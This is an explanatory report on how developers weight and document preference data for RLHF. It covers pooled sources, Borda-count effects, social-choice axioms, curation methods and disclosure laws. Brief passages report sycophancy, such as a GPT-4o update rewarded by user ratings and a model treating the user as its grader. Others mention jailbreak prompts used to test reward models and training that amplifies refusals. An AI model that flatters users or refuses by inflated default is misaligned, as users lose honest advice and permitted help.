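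How readily a model agrees with users can change late in training, even after SFT has shaped it, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The source of this agreement is also hard to trace, because it can come from labels that reward it directly, from training on a related value such as empathy, or from the model treating the user as its grader.

A model's political stance usually depends more on the SFT answers than on the preference data, because the two answers in an ordinary preference pair seldom take opposite sides on a political question. The base model may matter too, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base models. To explain a model's political slant, it therefore makes sense to check the SFT answers and the model that wrote them first, and then to look for a small group of preference pairs that consistently favours one side. A few thousand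 such pairs can change a model's stance more than a general dataset many times their size.

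## How to weight a mixture of preference sources

A developer who pools several preference datasets without choosing weights still weights each one by its size. Suppose labellers from two sources compare refusals with helpful answers to the same kinds of borderline request. Source A has 40,000 pairs, and its labellers prefer the refusal 80% of the time. Source B has 10,000 pairs, and its labellers prefer the refusal 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the refusal wins 34,000 of 50,000 comparisons, or 68%.

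If source *s* has a share *w<sub>s</sub>* of the total weight and its labellers prefer the refusal with probability *p<sub>s</sub>*, the pooled preference and the resulting reward gap are

$$p = \sum_s w_s\, p_s, \qquad r(\text{refusal}) - r(\text{answer}) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model trained on several groups' preferences learns this weighted average of them. Here the gap is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75 points in favour of refusing. If the developer counts each of B's pairs four times to give the sources equal weight, the refusal wins 50% of the weighted comparisons and the gap is zero.

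If the starting model refuses half the time and β = 0.5, the model trained on the pooled data refuses about 82% of the time, while the equally weighted one still refuses half the time. At β = 0.1, the model trained on the pooled data refuses more than 99.9% of the time, although even A's labellers preferred refusals in only 80% of pairs.

A reward model has to compromise between two sources only where their prompts are similar. If source A's prompts were about weapons and source B's were about medicines, the model could learn to favour refusals for one subject and answers for the other. One dataset often rewards behaviour that another penalises, such as refusing or joking, but a developer should check whether the labellers still disagree when they compare the same pairs of responses before deciding how much each source counts.

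### What a single score does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see, such as who the labeller was or what instructions they had. They prove that a reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average success against the others. With *m* answers, this is

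$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{b \neq a} \Pr(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score.

For example, suppose three groups of labellers compare three answers to the person whose sister wants to borrow money again:

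| Share of labellers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Refuse | Offer help with a budget | Lend the money |
| 40% | Offer help with a budget | Lend the money | Refuse |
| 15% | Refuse | Lend the money | Offer help with a budget |

Refusing beats each of the other answers by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count is 0.60. Offering budget help loses to refusing but beats lending by 85% to 15%, so its count is 0.625. The reward model therefore scores budget help highest, by about 0.07 points. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained model offers budget help about 67% of the time and refuses about 33%, although 60% of labellers put refusing first.

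*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every preference-training objective is a rule for making collective decisions, and that Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. In this example, choosing budget help is defensible because 85% of labellers rank it first or second, while 40% rank refusing last. But the result depends on which answers the dataset includes. Without the answer that recommends lending, refusing would win by 60% to 40%, so including that unpopular answer changes the winner even though the labellers' opinions stay the same.

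Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the largest group pretended to like budget help least, that option's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and refusing would win. Most paid workers have little reason to do this, but an organised group on a public voting site might.

Comparisons also don't record how much a preference matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However,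 the reward model still ranks the answers correctly when labellers disagree only because of random error that affects all answers alike.

### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness

HH-RLHF shows how pooling can affect a reward model in practice. The dataset has a helpfulness half and a harmlessness half, and a model trained on both has no label for which standard applied to a pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

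| Reward model | Training pairs | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. The cautious version judges an answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. This method roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with ordinary pooling, but lowered helpfulness by two points.

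The ranges can also reveal a conflict that nobody recorded. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two halves combined. A developer who sees such a drop should look for the disagreement before choosing weights.

### Axioms that reward models break

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, tests voting rules against axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

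- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, A must score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores must produce that ranking.

In the example with the sister, the reward model breaks the majority axiom. Majorities rank refusing first, budget help second and lending last, but the reward model ranks budget help above refusing.

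Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training can break both axioms when the reward model is linear, meaning it scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Breaking Pareto optimality is more surprising, because Borda count respects it when the scores are unrestricted. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how it happens. When labellers disagree, large score differences increase the training loss, so training limits their size. Common comparisons, and those between very different answers, have the most influence on the scores. The model may then rank two similar answers wrongly even when every labeller agrees which is better.

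More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. For linear models, they restored it in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the answers always differ by the same amount, but majority consistency can fail even then. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that meets both axioms, but it doesn't minimise a loss, so it fits poorly into ordinary training.

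These proofs rely on specially constructed cases and don't show how often real reward models violate the axioms. Large groups of labellers are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when a few written principles act as the voters, as in Constitutional AI, because a reward model that violates it could give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. Their positive result suggests that developers should balance the kinds of comparison in a mixture as well as the groups of labellers.

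### What each weighting rule does to the example

The table applies several rules to sources A and B, again with β = 0.5 and even starting odds.

| Rule | Weights of A and B | How often the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| By size | 80% and 20% | 82% |
| Equally by source | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| By benchmark score | Whichever mixture scores best | Depends on the benchmarks |
| By reliability | B's labels may count in reverse | Up to 94% |
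| By population share, if 70% of users resemble B's labellers | 30% and 70% | 27% |
| By protecting the worst-served group | Equal, whatever the groups' sizes | 50% |
| Keeping the groups separate | No shared weights | 94% for A's users, 6% for B's |

The same 50,000 labels can therefore produce a model that usually refuses or one that usually answers.

### By size

Weighting sources by size makes sense when they all sample the same population and their labels are equally reliable, because each additional pair then adds the same amount of information. Otherwise, it gives the most influence to whichever source is cheapest to collect, such as forum votes or AI labels.

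Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, compared weighting datasets by size with weighting them equally. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on three mixtures of chat, coding and safety data. The figures are average benchmark scores, and the last column is for an adaptive method they propose.

| Mixture | By size | Equally by dataset | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
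| Arena votes and coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 |
| UltraFeedback and safety | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Arena votes, coding and safety | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 |

The two default choices, weighting sources equally and weighting them by size, can both lower a model's scores. On the first mixture, both left the model slightly below the 36.1 it scored before preference training. On the third, equal weighting reduced the score on one coding test to 27.7%, compared with 50.0% for weighting by size.

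*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports cases where adding clean examples made the harmful ones more effective, so developers also can't assume that a large amount of good data will offset a little bad data.

### By benchmark score

Developers often try several mixtures and keep the one that scores best. *Tulu 3* (2024) chose its preference mix to maximise average performance on a set of development tests. This approach works well when the tests measure what the developer wants and have clear right answers.

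In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained copies of one 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets and tested them on 11 benchmarks. UltraFeedback gave the best average score, 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Training on Arena votes from 2024 reduced the average to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

The ranking of sources depends on which tests are included. Across the paper's six categories, HH-RLHF averages 58.1 and the 2023 Arena votes average 54.7. Without safety, the averages are 51.1 and 52.2, which reverses the order. If a developer weights sources by their average scores, the importance given to safety therefore also affects how much influence Arena's voters have on the mixture.

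Reward model scores can also be misleading. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of leading datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone, its RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8. But a language model trained with it did slightly worse overall, averaging 61.6 instead of 62.2.

Testing mixtures can save a developer from collecting unnecessary data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a mixture 30% smaller than Tulu 3's that does better on benchmarks, though the best composition depends on the task. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that more preference pairs didn't always help. Its developers started with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts, then tested removing each subject or making it half of the mixture. Extra prompts on a subject didn't reliably improve results on that subject, so a developer can't choose these proportions by intuition alone.

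### By reliability

If some labellers are careless or malicious, a developer can give their labels less weight. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value α<sub>*k*</sub> for each labeller *k* together with the reward:

$$\Pr(k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

A positive value means the labeller's choices count normally, a value near zero means they hardly count, and a negative value means they count in reverse. The method can therefore use the labels of someone who always picks the worse option instead of discarding them.

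Reversing all the scores and all the trust values fits the labels equally well, so the method has to assume that most labellers are reliable. In simulations where that was true, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. The researchers then tested it on simulated control tasks, where the correct goal was known.

Disagreements about values have no such known answer. If A's and B's labellers judged only refusals, a trust of 1 for A, a trust of −1 for B and a reward gap of ln 4 would fit both sets of labels perfectly. The method would then treat B's objections to refusing as evidence for refusing. In practice, the two groups would probably agree on much else, such as whether an answer is off topic, which would keep B's trust positive. But a disagreement about one subject could still reduce the influence of B's labels on every subject.

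Developers can reduce this risk by measuring labellers' reliability separately from their agreement with the majority. They can do this by having labellers judge some pairs twice. Labellers who contradict themselves are probably careless, while those who consistently disagree with the majority probably hold a different view.

### By population share

Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. A developer can do the same by weighting each group's labels by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the labels. This is most useful when the population is known and the labellers' backgrounds are on record, as they are in PRISM but not in the French government's arena.

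Unequal weights also make the result less precise. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of pair *i*. Giving source B 70% of the weight reduces the 50,000 pairs to the equivalent of about 19,500. If the underrepresented group had only 20 labellers, their personal quirks would gain influence along with the group's views.

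Representative labels don't guarantee proportionate behaviour, because training amplifies majorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aiming directly for proportionate answers. Its method infers which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons, even without records of who belonged to which group, and trains the model to reflect them. A setting controls the trade-off between proportionality and always choosing the option that beats all others head-to-head. Proportionality suits matters of taste better than safety, since a chatbot shouldn't help with a dangerous request 20% of the time just because 20% of people want it to.

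### By protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward *r<sub>u</sub>* for each group *u* and train the model to do as well as possible for the group that it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

When a model is trained on a single reward, its minimum mismatch with a group's preferences provably grows as the group's share of the labels shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. In one experiment, most labellers wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them concise.

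The rule is most attractive when a bad result for one group is much worse than a slightly less pleasing result for everyone else, as with the Pell Grant. But it ignores group size. In the refusal example, it gives A and B equal weight, and would even if B were only a few people. It also requires comparing rewards across groups, and a group with more consistent labels will appear to have stronger preferences.

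Corrado and colleagues' adaptive method applies a similar idea to datasets, and partly corrects for how hard each one is to learn. It first trains a specialist model on each dataset. Then it trains a general model, giving the most weight to the dataset where the general model's loss exceeds the specialist's by the most. A dataset full of contradictory labels doesn't automatically get the most weight, because the specialist's loss on it is high too. The method takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, and its success on benchmarks doesn't show that it would treat groups of people fairly.

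### By keeping groups separate

A developer can avoid the compromise by training a separate model for each community, or one model that is told which community it is answering. This works best for matters of taste that affect only the user, such as whether to use lists. The earlier Reddit experiment supports this approach, since giving a model the community's name made its answers more popular there, according to both GPT-4 and human judges.

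Training a separate model for each group requires enough labels from every group, and many people belong to several groups or to none that the developer has recorded. Personalisation can also give users what they want in ways that harm other people. A model that learns that a user likes to hear that relatives are selfish may give that user worse advice about a sister, whose preferences aren't counted. Developers therefore still need shared limits on harm and dishonesty, and to set them they must again decide how to weight different people's preferences.

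### Choosing item by item

Giving a whole dataset one weight treats its best and worst pairs alike. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead learn a weight for each pair. They start with a small, trusted target set and calculate how slightly changing each training pair's weight would affect the finished reward model's loss on that set. They then adjust the weights and repeat.

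The method weighted 155,577 Arena votes using a target set of 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding. The weights reduced the reward model's loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that always predicts even odds has a loss of 0.693, so the reward model had learned little about these subjects from the unweighted votes.

When every pair counted equally, adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes brought no improvement over the human votes alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. Driss and colleagues could also learn a weighting rule with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and apply it to models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the method learns whatever preferences the target set contains, so the people who choose that set decide which votes count as useful.

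Routing makes the choice earlier, by deciding who should label each pair. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels helps find the ones that are probably wrong. People then relabel only those pairs. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the work between machines, sending cases where the reward model is uncertain to a slower but stronger AI judge.

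Routing saves money when the system can identify which cases are difficult. It works less well when an AI labeller gives a wrong label with high confidence, or when a pair looks easy because the models share an assumption that many people would reject. Also sending people a random sample of the cases that seem easy would help reveal such errors.

### How Skywork combined human and AI curation

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used people and AI models together to clean 40 million public preference pairs. They began with a cycle that they ran eight times, covering about a million pairs:

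1. **Find the mistakes:** They trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on pairs that people had checked.
2. **Find similar pairs:** For each checked pair, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked ones. They took all eight if the reward model was wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer.
3. **Label them:** Several language models judged the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt.

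For the remaining data, they used the trained reward models and AI judges to check the existing labels without further human work. They kept 26 million pairs.

Curation mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs, much as Movva and colleagues did with Arena votes, raised the final model's average across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

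Separate tests of one cycle suggest that people were essential. Filtering by AI models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. But the people also needed help:

| What the human labellers had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
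| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules | 74.2 |

Much of the benefit of "human" curation therefore came from giving people instructions and ways to check facts. That is good evidence for spending more on each human label, at least for questions that a search or test can help answer.

It is weaker evidence about contested preferences, because such filters can remove a minority's honest choices along with mistakes. The benchmarks may not reveal this loss. In the study by Bao and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 did little better than chance at predicting which research hypotheses scientists would prefer.

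### What experiments can settle

Experiments can show whether two groups disagree on the same pairs, whether the disagreement persists when people have time to check the facts, and how a given weight changes the finished model. If A's labellers preferred refusals only because they wrongly believed that the requested information was secret, correcting that belief could remove much of the conflict. Researchers can also survey people about how much an answer matters to them, which would reveal the low-income students' need for information about grants.

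No experiment can determine whether a large benefit to a few students should outweigh a small annoyance to many others. Choosing whose preferences to count is also a value judgement, because a chatbot's current users, a country's citizens and everyone affected by the chatbot's answers can want different things.

Developers can make these decisions less arbitrary by choosing the purpose of the weights before they see benchmark results. They can then train models with several weightings and measure how each group rates them. If each group rates the models about equally, the choice of weighting matters little. If one weighting is better for every group, the developer should use it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which groups' preferences to prioritize.

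## How to document where preference data came from

A developer needs to know how each source of preference data was made to weight it sensibly. Public preference datasets often contain little more than the text of each pair and a label showing which response was preferred, so this information has to come from a written record. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for such records, but none was designed for preference pairs.

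### What the existing forms cover

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some suit preference data well, such as those about how much crowdworkers earned and whether the creators kept the raw data. But the datasheet includes no question about which model wrote an answer or what sampling settings it used.

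Data Statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, add details about the labellers, such as their native language. They also describe the people who wrote the text, which is possible for forum replies but not for answers that a model wrote.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) covers labelling in the most detail. Its questions ask for the exact instructions, how the developer selected labellers and what they earned, patterns of disagreement, and how individual responses became the final labels. The form is written for human labellers, so it has no place to record a judge model and its prompt. None of the three forms has a field for a dataset's weight in a training mixture.

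Whichever form a developer uses, somebody has to fill it in while the work is going on. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the questions for experts describing datasets that other people had made, and dropped the ones about pay and labelling because the experts would rarely know the answers.

### Prompts and answers

A useful record of preference data can follow the three steps of making the data. It should state who wrote the prompts, why they wrote them, and which ones the builder removed. Without this information, a developer can't tell whether labellers penalised refusals because they wanted the answers themselves, as many LMArena visitors do, or for some other reason.

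The record should list the exact version of each model that generated answers, the instructions it received, its temperature and the number of answers per prompt. Without the instructions, for example, a reader could mistake the penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment for a political preference, because they wouldn't know that the model was told to represent diverse values.

### Labellers and judges

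The record should state whose judgement the labels represent. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, researchers on a 2019 OpenAI project gave labellers about 100 of their own comparisons as examples, and another OpenAI project in 2020 aimed for summaries that the researchers themselves would judge good. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's labellers to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Both kinds of label are called "human preferences", but only the Community Alignment labels are meant to show what the labellers themselves think.

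The documentation should also name whoever wrote the labelling instructions. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the values in labels often come from project managers or clients with power over the labellers.

The record should also cover labellers' recruitment, screening, demographics and pay, and how much each person contributed. Community Alignment's vendor paid labellers $28–90 an hour, depending on education and country. The median labeller completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. In HH-RLHF, about 20 people produced most of the data, so a few workers' habits could have shaped the whole dataset.

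If a model supplied the labels, the record should include the model's version, its full prompt, the order in which the answers appeared, and any later change to its scores. It should also include how often the model failed to return a valid preference. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, reports a few such failures. If a model fails mostly on sensitive subjects, dropping its failures removes examples on those subjects from the data.

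Agreement rates need a note on who agreed with whom. In *TaP*'s test on 300 samples, models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Without that note, the models' higher rate would look like better labelling, although the models may share the same mistakes.

### Ties, filtering and weight

The rule for handling ties can change a model's behaviour even when the labels stay the same. Suppose 40% of labellers prefer answer A, 20% prefer B and 40% call them equal. If the developer drops the ties, A wins by 2 to 1. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A wins by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.5, the theoretically optimal trained model gives A 80% of the time under the first rule and 69% under the second.

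Filtering can have a larger effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the most inconsistent labellers from RLHF data. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't prove that the filtered labels are better, but a developer who receives only one version can't know that the other exists. The record should therefore describe every filter and relabelling step, and the builder should keep the original labels.

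The weight of each source in the final mixture also depends on how the developer forms pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the sources of a public mixture called RLHFlow. UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 of its 796,391 pairs, or 43%. UltraFeedback has only about 64,000 prompts, but each has four answers, which can form six pairs. With one pair per prompt, its share would fall to about 12%. A record should therefore give the number of prompts and pairs from each source, and any extra weight applied in training.

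### A record for Stanford's Reddit dataset

The table applies these fields to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

| Field | Entry | What cannot be found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Posts from 18 subreddits with a score of at least 10; no edited posts or adult content | Posts that moderators or authors deleted before collection |
| Answers | Replies by forum members with a score of at least 2; none by moderators or the person who asked | Replies deleted before collection |
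| Labellers | Unpaid Reddit users, who as a whole are disproportionately male and mostly from Western countries | Who voted on a given reply, and how many people read it |
| Instructions | None from the dataset's builders; voters could see the running score | What each voter was judging |
| Judge model | None | |
| Ties and disagreement | The reply with the higher score wins, so equal scores produce no pair | How many upvotes and downvotes make up a score |
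| Filtering | The winner must not have been posted before the loser | How the winner would have done with the same exposure |
| Weight | Set by whoever trains on it; 93,301 pairs, or 12%, in RLHFlow | Its weight in models whose developers don't publish their mixtures |

Most of these gaps can't be filled, because the builders never had the information. A score of 12 could mean 12 upvotes, or 112 upvotes and 100 downvotes, which would reflect very different communities. Someone who commissions labels can avoid such gaps by saving each labeller's choices.

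The last row also shows why a mixture needs its own record. RLHFlow contains only about a quarter of SHP's 385,563 pairs, and the count doesn't identify which pairs were included. A model trained only on pairs with large score leads would learn something different from one trained on a random subset.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies did worst on the 34 kinds that cover the data, computing and other resources used to build a model, averaging 9.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of these points, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none.

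The fall from 2024 partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company selling AI models can disclose much more, though IBM may have less to lose than the developers of the leading models.

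The index includes the instructions for human-made data, the workers' pay and location, and the sources of synthetic data. But it covers only the five largest sources of each kind. A source's size is a poor guide to its influence, because changing 1,000 labels or fewer has made reward models much more likely to score refusals above other responses. A company could also get a full score without publishing its rule for handling ties.

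System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, may say very little about preference data. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "preference selection", which confirms that people still compare answers but doesn't show what they prefer. NVIDIA declined to take part in the index, but it names the main preference sources for Nemotron 3 Nano and has published the HelpSteer3 dataset.

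Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee more detail about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Tulu and Olmo projects disclosed more. Readers can work out from Tulu 3's published scoring rule that a helpful but false response may be preferred, and outside researchers could test the effect of Olmo's labels because they had the preference pairs.

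### What the law requires

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on 12 points, including the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size, any cleaning, collection dates and use of synthetic data. For labelled datasets, developers must describe "the types of labels used". Stating that a dataset contains pairwise preferences would probably satisfy that item. The list doesn't cover who the labellers were or what instructions they followed.

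The first disclosures were correspondingly vague. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes those from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists users, "human trainers and researchers" and synthetic data among its sources. These categories may or may not include thumbs-up ratings, contractors' rankings and AI feedback. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the statute item by item but describes the company's data just as generally, as commissioned datasets and "synthetic distilled data".

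The law remains in force while xAI challenges it. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement (PPC Land, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, so the decision will not settle the constitutional questions.

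The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The European Commission's template for the summary covers alignment data as well as pretraining data. It sorts data into broad categories such as public datasets, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, so thumbs-up ratings and AI feedback belong under different headings. It has no separate field for labellers' instructions or disagreements. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could begin enforcing this requirement in August 2026.

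OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated September 2, 2026, describes the types and quantities of data for the model and all its later releases. If a later release added a reward based on users' ratings, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did, such a summary might not mention it.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

AI companies' main objection to disclosure is trade secrecy. In its lawsuit, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later added that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish, and that the summaries the law requires help people judge where a system's biases come from. In its *xAI v. Bonta*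 (2026) brief, the Knight Institute supports the law, arguing that a few large companies control the information about how their systems work.

xAI's argument is stronger for some fields than for others. A list of suppliers or the exact weights of a mixture could save a competitor months of experiments. The rule for ties, the range of pay and the number of labellers would give away much less, and they explain a good deal about the labels. Developers could publish those fields and show the rest to auditors in confidence.

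Labellers have reason to want some details kept private, since age, nationality and gender together might identify someone in a team of 40 contractors. Díaz and colleagues advise dataset builders to guard against this and to tell labellers in advance how they will release the data. Publishing only totals for each group protects labellers better, but it prevents outsiders from reweighting the labels or checking whether two groups disagreed. Giving approved researchers access to the individual records is a reasonable compromise.

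Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets always add work, and expect developers to produce them only if they fit existing routines. For preference data, much of the record already exists during collection, because somebody has to write the instructions, choose the sampling temperature and pay the workers. Saving these details during collection takes much less work than reconstructing them later.

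### Checking a record against the labels

A developer may still learn little from a complete record about how a model will behave. Llama and Gemma reward models learned different values from the same preference pairs, and nobody could have predicted that from a description of the labellers. Gebru and colleagues themselves warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or that the dataset measures what its creators intended.

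An automated audit of the labels, like the one by Movva and colleagues, can narrow this gap. If the instructions tell labellers to ignore formatting but answers with lists keep beating answers of the same length without them, the developer knows that the labels don't match the instructions. Argilla found UltraFeedback's faulty scores through a similar mismatch.

A record of where the data came from also helps explain what an audit finds. A penalty on cautious answers could come from the labellers' taste, an instruction to reward directness, or a filter that removed dissenting votes, and a developer can't tell which from the labels alone. A developer who has kept the original labels can run the audit before and after each filter. If the penalty appears only after a filter is applied, that filter caused it.

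Audits also require details that builders often discard, such as which labels came from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether each labeller is consistent, which is impossible without this information. Recording an anonymous number for each labeller during collection is enough, and it takes almost no effort.
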